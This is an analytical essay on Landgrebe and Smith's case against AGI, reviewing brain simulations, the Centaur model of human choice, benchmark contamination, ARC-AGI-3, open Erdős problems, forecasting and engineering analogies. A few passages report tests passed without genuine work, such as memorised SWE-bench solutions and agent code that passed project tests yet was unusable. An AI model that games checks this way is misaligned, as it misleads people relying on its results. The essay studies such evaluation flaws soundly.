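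BAAIWorm, a simulation from 2024, does better. It has 136 of the worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and the body's movements change what the simulated worm senses next. It zigzags towards food as real worms do. Its developers adjusted the strengths of the synapses, rather than measuring each one, until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms, so even this model of mechanism depends on fitting.

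Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained networks on neural recordings from 284 worms without modelling the biology. The networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Each doubling of the data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend continued, predicting two minutes of activity would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. That is a large number, but worms are cheap to keep. The worm is therefore weaker evidence for B2 than it once seemed, though nobody has yet simulated its full range of behaviour.

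### The fruit fly

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly from its wiring diagram. Each neuron has a voltage *v* and an input *g* from other neurons, which change according to

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀))/T and dg/dt = −g/τ.

V₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 mV, then returns to rest. Each time an excitatory neuron fires, it raises the input *g* of every neuron it contacts by 0.275 mV per synapse. An inhibitory neuron lowers *g* by the same amount. By these equations, one spike through one synapse raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 mV, so the neuron fires only if spikes arrive through about 160 synapses at once. The researchers took the other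 parameters from earlier work, so the 0.275 mV was the only free one.

Stimulating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons activated a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. The researchers then compared the simulation with living flies, using light to activate chosen neurons. Of 106 types of neuron, the simulation predicted that 11 would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. It predicted no effect for the other 95, but 4 of them also made the proboscis extend. The simulation was therefore right about 101 types, whereas predicting "no effect" every time would have been right about 92.

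Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiments. Excluding the predictions for the 106 neuron types, most of which had no effect, the figure was 84%. The simulation also led to a discovery about a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had thought attracted flies to food. It predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, and experiments confirmed this.

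The simulation has no hunger, learning or body. Because all its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates a few of them, it did badly with some neurons that work by inhibiting others. Its neurons also differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit. Landgrebe and Smith stress that a complex system's interactions depend on what kind of thing each element is, but for feeding and grooming, a model could ignore most differences between kinds of neurons and still be right most of the time.

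Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues (2024) built a network with the known connections of 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system. They set its 734 other parameters by training it to detect motion, without using any neural recordings. The activity of its neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can obtain the parameters of a complex system, but training the network on a task that the circuit performs gave useful values.

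### Mouse visual cortex

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on recordings of neurons in the visual cortex of several mice watching natural videos. The network predicts each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's own behaviour, such as running. With a little extra training, it worked for new mice. It also predicted responses to stimuli unlike the training videos, including moving dots and noise patterns.

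The network models the mouse's neural activity but not the mechanism that produces it, because the network's units don't correspond to the mouse's neurons and connections. It shows that a learned model of part of a mammal's brain can stay accurate under some distribution shift. But the shift was fairly mild, since the same neurons were still responding to pictures on a screen. The network doesn't model what the mouse remembers, wants or does next.

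### Prospects for emulating larger brains

Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole-brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. As of 2025, nobody had recorded that large a share of any animal's brain at single-neuron resolution. The best recordings covered about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half the neurons in the worm, and were mostly too slow to catch individual spikes. Recording a whole mammalian brain this way will probably remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

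Mapping dead brains is progressing faster. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm wiring diagram to about $100 for zebrafish larvae. At that price, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The largest human sample mapped in this detail is about a cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked the reconstructions of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

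Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Landgrebe and Smith's figure of 10²⁶ particles applies to an exact physical simulation, which none of these projects attempts. The fly simulation was useful with only two changing numbers per neuron, but a faithful copy of a human brain might need far more detail, including hormones and changing synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, call for long-term funding for the field, but they describe human-scale simulations as feasibility tests with simplified biology.

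### Chaos or criticality

For his doubt that healthy brains are chaotic, Simon cites *How Critical is Brain Criticality?*, a 2022 review by Jordan O'Byrne and Karim Jerbi. Suppose each active neuron activates σ others on average. If σ is below 1, activity dies out, and if it is above 1, activity grows until something stops it. The critical value is 1. Below it, one active neuron leads on average to a total of

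1 + σ + σ² + … = 1/(1 − σ)

activations, counting itself. That is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 50 when σ is 0.98.

In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz found that the sizes of bursts of activity in slices of rat cortex roughly followed the distribution expected when σ is 1. In 2018 Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann estimated σ at about 0.98 in the cortex of living animals, slightly below critical. The *edge of chaos* is a related borderline, at which the Lyapunov exponent is zero and small errors neither grow nor shrink exponentially. O'Byrne and Jerbi review evidence that brains work near such borderlines, and suggest that a brain's distance from criticality could help researchers study cognitive states and mental illness.

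There is also evidence that small disturbances in the brain spread quickly. In 2010 Michael London, Arnd Roth and colleagues estimated that one extra spike in a neuron in a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. They concluded that the cortex probably relies on average firing rates, which are less sensitive to such disturbances than the timing of single spikes is. So spike timing could be chaotic while the averages that matter for behaviour are fairly stable.

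Simon's doubt matters for B3, the claim that the brain is a complex system, only if a complex system must have all seven properties. A near-critical brain also might not be easy to model, because activity in distant regions can become related. Researchers therefore might not be able to divide the brain into small neighbourhoods as they did with the flame front.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. They collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments and wrote out each person's session as text. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters, added new parameters equal to 0.15% of that number, and trained only the new ones.

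They scored each forecast by −ln p, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better. The average scores were:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar type of game with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
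| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that the model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, and 0.56 means 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks, in all but one of the familiar experiments. But those models were at a disadvantage, because Binz and colleagues gave each of them one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could pick up a person's habits from earlier choices in the session. In the game with three options, the specialised model used parameters from a two-option game and did barely better than random guessing, which would score ln 3 ≈ 1.10. On logical reasoning, Centaur beat Llama but typically gave the participant's actual answer a probability of only about 19%.

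The researchers also let Centaur play three games by itself, feeding its own choices back in. In one, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did. In another, its runs showed the same mixture of learning strategies that different people use.

### What Centaur's critics found

People need to know the task to choose sensibly. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, and Xie and Zhu (2025) each used four experiments to test whether Centaur also needs this information to predict people's choices. Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left little besides the person's earlier choices. This suggests that it often relies on patterns in the choices themselves. For example, someone who has pressed the same button ten times will probably press it again, whatever the buttons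 do.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, think this can't be the whole explanation. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, then hid what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, but left their choices in place. Across roughly 30 experiments, this removed about 76% of what the models had learned, so the models must have been using the content of the experiments as well as the sequence of choices.

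Oh and Gobet's results on unfamiliar experiments are less favourable. On the original set of experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, and all fourteen models beat the study's best general language model without such training. On 18 experiments from outside the set, only three did. Larger models did better on these experiments, but Oh and Gobet conclude that performance is limited mainly by the range of experiments in the training data. This conclusion is close to what Landgrebe and Smith say about distribution shift.

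Papers also disagree about how closely the behaviour Centaur generates resembles people's. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data from models like Centaur as often hard to distinguish from human data. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on three tasks and found that its behaviour differed systematically from people's, even though it predicted their choices well. Both findings are possible because a model predicting a person's choices is given the person's actual choice after each prediction, whereas a model generating behaviour has to continue from its own choices, including its mistakes. Since each side tested only a few tasks, the answer may depend on the task.

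### Agents modelled on individuals

Centaur learns about a participant only from the current session. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to model individuals in more depth. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

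The agents matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, about 69% of the time. The people matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the agents' rate was 85% of the people's own. Agents given only basic facts such as age, sex and political views reached about 71% on this relative measure, so much of the accuracy didn't require an interview. In economic games, the interviews gave no clear advantage.

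Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues obtained weaker results in 2025. They built agents from people's answers to a long series of questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The correlation between an agent's answers and the person's averaged about 0.2, and the agents' answers varied less than people's did. An agent can match many of a person's survey answers because people's opinions tend to go together in familiar ways, but it may still respond differently from that person to something new.

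### Fit, mechanism and adequacy

A good fit to behaviour is weak evidence about mechanism, because many processes can produce the same choices. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that the same method could fit data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions the inference from matching human behaviour to sharing human mechanisms.

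Binz and colleagues used the activity of Centaur's units to predict brain scans of people playing a game, and these predictions were better than those from Llama's units. But in scans of people reading sentences, the correlation improved by only 0.007. Such correlations could also arise because the network and the brain respond to the same features of the task, even if they process them differently.

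A fitted model can still help researchers find an explicit one. In an experiment where people chose between products based on expert ratings, Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple rule did not. They revised the rule to account for these choices, and it then fitted people's behaviour as well as Centaur did. The final rule is a weighted average of two strategies and can be written on one line.

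None of these models is synoptic. The fly simulation is adequate for choosing which neurons to study next, and Centaur is adequate for predicting choices in familiar types of experiment. Landgrebe and Smith accept partial models, so these results don't refute B2. But Centaur counts against B1 for the behaviour it covers, because it predicts people's choices without modelling their neurons.

In these studies, a model also scores better when it makes the same choices as people, including their bad ones, but an AGI wouldn't have to copy those. A calculator is a poor model of how people do long division because it doesn't make their mistakes, such as failing to carry a digit, but it is better at division than they are.

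## Tests of AI systems on problems they have not seen

In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests if developers keep the test material out of training and keep renewing it. Their reason is that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (a token is a word or word fragment). Chatbots already answer messages that nobody has typed before, so the prediction is worth testing only if it refers to new *kinds* of problem.

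### The case against benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench, which consists of 2,294 problems reported in real Python projects. A model has to change the project's code so that it passes the project's own tests. Developers often advertised new models with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, and the best systems scored nearly 80%.

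In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Its evaluators had examined 138 problems that a strong model didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

Faulty tests make a model's score too low, and memorised solutions make it too high. Both can affect the same problem. If a test requires a detail that the problem description leaves out, a model that passes has probably seen the answer.

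SWE-bench Pro (2025) uses code that is less likely to be in the training data. Leading models at first scored about 23% on it, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the gap is due to SWE-bench Pro's longer and harder tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 56.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex on the public part of SWE-bench Pro.

Multiple-choice tests have similar problems. In 2024 Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong answers to each question in a popular test and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 supplied the exact wording 57% of the time, which is hard to explain unless its training data included the questions. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies that found no reliable way to detect every type of contamination. When developers use other AI models as judges, those models tend to rate longer answers higher,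 and citations and formatting can also sway their ratings.

Chatbot Arena avoids fixed questions by letting users compare two anonymous answers to their own prompts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best score can inflate a model's result even if all the versions are equally good. If each measured score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest of 27 will on average be about 20 points too high.

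Landgrebe and Smith see all this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Evaluators share some of their concerns. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models, gave more weight in September to tests it keeps private.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed tests don't prove their thesis and that models still achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests that resist contamination. Even a perfect test couldn't confirm that no machine will *ever* achieve AGI, because a failure is evidence about one model on one date with one budget. If a model solves none of 68 problems randomly sampled from a given kind, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate on that kind of problem is below about 4%, and we learn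 little about next year's models.

A success can be more decisive than a failure. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's results on unsolved mathematics problems an "existence proof", because one genuine solution shows that a machine can produce one. But to refute Landgrebe and Smith's whole thesis, a machine would have to cope with the full range of human problems. Their prediction about new kinds of problem is easier to refute, if both sides agree beforehand on what counts as new and as coping.

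### The Tower of Hanoi

Landgrebe and Smith think the failure they predict is already obvious from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. It tested *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on four puzzles that the researchers could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least

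2ⁿ − 1

moves, or 31 for 5 disks and 1,023 for 10.

The reasoning models did better than ordinary language models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both failed almost completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less before answering, although they had room to write more. They did no better when the prompt included a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi.

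A model that can reason could still fail this way, because the chance of an error grows with the number of moves. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will complete 7 disks in about 88% of attempts and 10 disks in about 36%. With 15 disks it will almost never succeed.

Alex Lawsen soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed an AI model as a co-author. He pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution. He also argued that the longest lists of moves exceeded the models' output limits, and reported that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained errors.

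Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated two of the tests. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers once the researchers used only solvable versions. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, even when they could give their moves a few at a time, so output limits weren't the whole explanation. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They gave each move to a separate call to a language model and used votes to catch mistakes. Because people designed this division of labour, the result shows that engineers can make such models reliable but doesn't show that the models would have found the method themselves.

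The Tower of Hanoi is also strange evidence for a claim about unfamiliar problems, since it is one of the best-known puzzles in computer science. The river crossings fit the claim better. Shojaee and colleagues found that one model could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but not an 11-move river crossing, and suggested that its training had included few examples of river crossings. The 11-move crossing has a solution, so Lawsen's objection doesn't apply to it.

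### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is much closer to the kind of test that Landgrebe and Smith ask for. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, released it in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games that people designed by hand and that give the player no instructions, rules or goals. Each game uses a grid of 64 × 64 cells. The player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it by acting and seeing what changes. Later levels combine earlier mechanics into harder puzzles. The games require no language or specialised knowledge. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, and the organisers keep 55 for their own evaluations and another 55 for a competition.

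The score depends on efficiency as well as success. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that needs more actions than the baseline loses credit quadratically, so taking twice as many earns about a quarter of the credit for a level, and taking ten times as many earns about 1%. A model can therefore complete some levels slowly and still score near zero.

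According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans can solve every game in the benchmark, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March. The highest score was 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by 24 July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

All these scores come from the organisers' standard *harness*, the software that shows a model the screen and carries out its moves. In this harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% from a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own tools for managing long tasks. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so that the model can continue. OpenAI had argued for these features in July. In OpenAI's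 *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved more than the first level in the standard harness.

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore comes from the set-up, not from progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. It adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off, far more than it scored in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

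The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter may be better for comparing machines with people. Human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and the adapter gives the model something similar without telling it anything about the games. Other harnesses can contain people's knowledge of a game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one that the organisers built with as much human intelligence as possible, and it scored 95.3% on the public games in April.

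In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, but found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The 62.7% run cost much more than human play, at $26,098, or about $475 a game. Human players received about $13 a game plus a small bonus for each game they completed.

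Landgrebe and Smith don't discuss these results in their October paper, which came out a month later. They could answer that the games have fixed rules and are therefore logic systems, which they expect machines to handle. ARC Prize similarly concedes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, don't represent the complexity of the real world, and don't show that Astra is an AGI. But Landgrebe and Smith explained AlphaGo's success by the complete rules of Go and the examples that engineers supplied. Astra had to discover the rules, and the games that counted towards its score weren't public.

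Opus 5 may still have practised on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that targeted training could account for the model's sudden improvement, which Anthropic hasn't explained. The public games make such training possible, so ARC-AGI-3 doesn't fully meet the demand for a test that nobody can optimise for. Opus 5's result still counts against the view that machines can't cope with an unfamiliar set of rules, unless Landgrebe and Smith define "unfamiliar" so that no game with fixed rules qualifies.

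### Open problems in mathematics

A model can't memorise the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Companies have announced several AI solutions to such problems, but the mathematician Terence Tao objected in 2026 that they publicise successes and not failures, so we can't tell how often the models succeed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes this objection and presents a benchmark meant to answer it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting. All were unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in the proof-checking language Lean. It gets one attempt, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

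Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and that four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

One of the extra solutions was to Problem 1 on Bloom's website, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this in two of four attempts. The two successful attempts cost $405 and $1,384, both over the benchmark's budget, so the official score of 3% depends partly on how much Epoch was willing to spend.

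That score also understates the models' mathematical ability if they find arguments that they can't write in Lean. One AI-generated proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, because the Lean version had to build up a result that the paper could cite. A low score here doesn't show that machines are worse than people at mathematics, since almost any mathematician who spent 72 hours on each problem would score zero. Mathematicians had left all 68 problems unsolved, many after decades of work.

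By 29 October, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The solutions from that collection don't count towards any model's score because OpenAI didn't follow the benchmark's protocol.

AI systems do better on easier problems. The First Proof project used ten research problems that mathematicians had solved without publishing the proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, expert referees graded 39 solutions from four AI systems and passed at least one solution for 7 of the 10 problems.

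Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem can be solved with a small change to known methods, so a solution need not contain an important new idea. That is also true of solutions found by people. If Landgrebe and Smith think that machines in general, not just AlphaGo, can't solve problems they haven't encountered, the Erdős results are counterexamples. Landgrebe and Smith could still reply that mathematics, like Go, has exact rules and a reliable way to check answers, and that the world outside has neither.

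### Questions about the future

In forecasting tournaments, forecasters predict real events, such as whether a government will fall, how many people will die in a conflict or whether a share price will rise by a certain date. The answers don't exist when the forecasters make their predictions, so no developer can have trained a model on them, and the organisers keep adding new questions. Politics, war and markets are all complex systems on Landgrebe and Smith's account. Of all the tests so far, these tournaments are the closest to what Landgrebe and Smith ask for.

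The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where *p* is the predicted probability of an event and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute launched ForecastBench in 2024 to compare language models with people. At first, the median forecast of ordinary members of the public beat every model. By October 2025 several models had overtaken it, but *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, were still ahead. They had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Well-calibrated forecasters who were always 91% and 89% sure would get roughly these scores. The institute extrapolated the trend and estimated that models would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026, with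 a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. A program has an advantage in such tournaments because it can forecast every question and update its answers constantly. Models can also do well on some questions by repeating a prediction market's current odds, which come from human forecasters.

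Landgrebe and Smith could reply that forecasting doesn't involve acting in the world, and that most of these questions concern familiar types of events over a few weeks or months. Even so, the models forecast better than most people, though not as well as the best forecasters. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can't cope at all with material absent from their training.

### From test scores to finished work

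Evidence that AI systems can pass tests without finishing the job gives Landgrebe and Smith better support. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from real software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use, because it lacked adequate documentation or tests of its own, or had other faults that a maintainer would want to fix. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each solution that had passed.

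Larger jobs were even harder for AI agents. In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported much better results on GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. In blind comparisons, professionals rated Claude Opus 4.1's output as good as an expert's or better almost half the time. GDPval tasks come with a clear request and the necessary files, whereas a freelance project can take days and combine many kinds of work in several formats.

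These figures are for models that are at least a year old, and scores can change a lot in six months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra. That leaves a gap in the evidence, because OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work, and a high score on short games can't establish that a model does such work as well as people do.

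## Whether the argument rules out too much

An argument proves too much if its premises would also rule out something that plainly exists. In 1934 the French zoologist Antoine Magnan wrote that, according to a calculation from the laws of air resistance, insects cannot fly. Since insects do fly, anyone could tell that the calculation contained a mistake, even without knowing what it was. (It left out the way flapping wings stir the air.)

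Rapaport objects that if Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning were sound, we could reasonably conclude that nobody can have a scientific theory of anything in the physical world, because all of it is too complex. Yet scientists understand much of it well enough.

Landgrebe and Smith can answer such objections by narrowing a premise so that it no longer rules out something that exists. Magnan, for example, could have said that his calculation applied only to fixed wings. We then have to check whether the narrower premise still rules out AGI.

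### Engineering and friction

In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that engineers can make a device that meets given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Later in the same paper they said that engineers need some way to test a machine, but that it need not be mathematical. Their example was braking by friction, as with car or aeroplane tyres, for which they said no mathematical model exists. If no such model exists, their first claim implies that nobody could have engineered brakes.

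The second statement isn't quite right, because engineers do have formulas for braking. A car travelling at speed *v* stops in a distance of about

d = v² / (2μg),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the friction between tyre and road. At 100 km/h the car needs about 49 metres if μ is 0.8, a typical value for dry asphalt, and about 98 metres if μ is 0.4. Landgrebe and Smith may mean that nobody can derive μ from the physics of rubber and asphalt. Engineers measure it instead. For finer work they use a formula by the Dutch engineer Hans Pacejka,

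F = D · sin(C · arctan(Bx − E·(Bx − arctan(Bx)))),

where F is the braking force and *x* is how much the tyre slips. Engineers find B, C, D and E by fitting the curve to tests of real tyres. They call it the Magic Formula, because Pacejka chose its shape to match the data and did not derive it from physics.

Landgrebe and Smith have to decide whether such a formula counts as a model. If it does, engineers can get the model they need by fitting a curve to data, and a trained neural network is a model of the same kind with many more parameters. If it doesn't, engineers can build things that work without a model. Either way, the claim that engineering requires a model gives no reason to think AGI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith could object that tyre tests cover most of the conditions a tyre will meet, while no training data could cover human life. But that is their argument about data, which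 they would have to defend separately from the claim about engineering.

The history of engineering also counts against requiring a model before building something. Rapaport points out that people built steam engines and computers, two of Landgrebe and Smith's examples, without being able to analyse them completely. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of heat engines.

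Landgrebe and Smith greatly admire AlphaFold, a recent DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and is a product of trial and error. In 2024 they quoted Landgrebe's remark that designing such networks is "like alchemy", because engineers try different data and architectures until something works. They added that AlphaFold does worse on proteins from families whose structures nobody has yet determined by experiment. This limits what it can do, but the engineers still built it without a theory that told them beforehand which design would succeed.

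### Computers as physical systems

A computer is a driven system, since it works only while it has electricity. Landgrebe and Smith's 2024 rule is that any one of the seven properties is enough to make a system complex, so by that rule every computer is complex. In their 2026 paper they also count all of inanimate nature as complex. If nobody can adequately model a complex system, it seems to follow that nobody can adequately model a laptop. Yet they class every computer as a logic system, whose behaviour we can predict.

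Computers can also be chaotic. In *Chaos in computer performance*, Berry, Gracia Pérez and Temam (2006) measured the performance of microprocessors running several programs. For some programs, performance varied without repeating and was about as sensitive to small differences in the starting state as textbook examples of chaos. They concluded that detailed performance predictions are unlikely for these programs. *Prediction in Projection* (2018) also treats a running computer as a dynamical system, whose behaviour ranges from regular cycles to high-dimensional chaos and affects running time and memory use. But a program that sorts names will produce the same list even if its speed varies chaotically.

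Landgrebe and Smith usually answer that the classification depends on what we are considering. For example, they call a nuclear reactor a logic system but say that it becomes complex when it gets out of control. They could call a computer a logic system when we describe its outputs and a complex system when we describe its heat and timing. They could also say that "nature" excludes artefacts, but silicon and copper obey the same physics in a chip as in the ground. The chip is predictable because of its design. In one old family of chips, any input below 0.8 volts counts as a 0 and any input above 2 volts counts as a 1, so small voltage disturbances don't change the result.

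This answer explains how computers can behave predictably, but it weakens the argument about brains. If a driven and sometimes chaotic object can still do something predictable, then the brain's complexity (B3) doesn't show that nobody can model the part of its activity that produces intelligence. Simon points out that circuits leak and neurons may misfire, and asks whether these departures from orderly computation are just noise or essential to intelligence. The authors' evidence from disease and intoxication doesn't settle this, since a laptop also fails when its battery overheats, yet we can run its programs on another computer without modelling the battery.

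### A model's medium and its content

The book gives a short argument for B2 that relies on computers being logic systems. As Simon quotes it, every program consists of basic computable functions, so it is always a model of a logic system, even when people use it to approximate a complex system. When the program runs, it becomes a process inside the computer, which is not part of that complex system.

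Simon objects that this confuses a model's medium with its content. A contour map is flat, but it can represent a mountain. Likewise, a running program is a process in a logic system, but as a mathematical model it can represent something other than a logic system. If logic systems could represent only logic systems, a computer's weather forecast couldn't be about the weather. But Landgrebe and Smith said in 2023 that forecasts partly emulate the weather.

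Simon's main example is the Game of Life. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. The rule is short, but we generally have to run the game to find out what a pattern will do. Simon considers a stricter standard, under which an adequate model has to predict a system's behaviour without fully simulating it. Complex systems might then have no adequate models. But by the same standard the Game of Life could be a complex system, and it runs on any laptop, so a system could be complex and still run on a computer.

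In his 2023 review, Simon also looked for the seven properties in neural networks. During training, a network's parameters can follow the border between two basins of attraction, where a tiny difference determines which basin they enter. After training, different layers do different jobs, much like the different kinds of element in a cell. The attention mechanism lets the network use context by weighing how each word relates to the others. These matches are fairly loose, since engineers fixed the layers and the training rule in advance, whereas an organism's parts and boundaries can change in ways nobody specified.

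Landgrebe and Smith replied that similar output doesn't make a program complex. They compared the Game of Life to a Penrose tiling, a pattern that never repeats even though a logic system can generate it. They added that ChatGPT's output somewhat resembles a person's, but that ChatGPT is still not a complex system, because nobody can model a complex system mathematically. That last claim is B2, which the argument was supposed to establish, so the reply can't defend the argument.

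### Evolution

Natural selection produced human brains without any model of them. From this, Schulz and Hastings infer that intelligence can arise without explicit design. They add that an intelligent artificial system would be unpredictable almost by definition. Such a system would therefore not be a machine in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, but people might still be able to create it.

Landgrebe and Smith agree that evolution produced intelligence. In 2024 they answered that it did so through the interaction of a huge number of complex systems since life began, and that there is no coherent scenario in which computers would develop intelligence this way by themselves. They added that engineers could not set up such a process, because we have no mathematical model of how evolution works.

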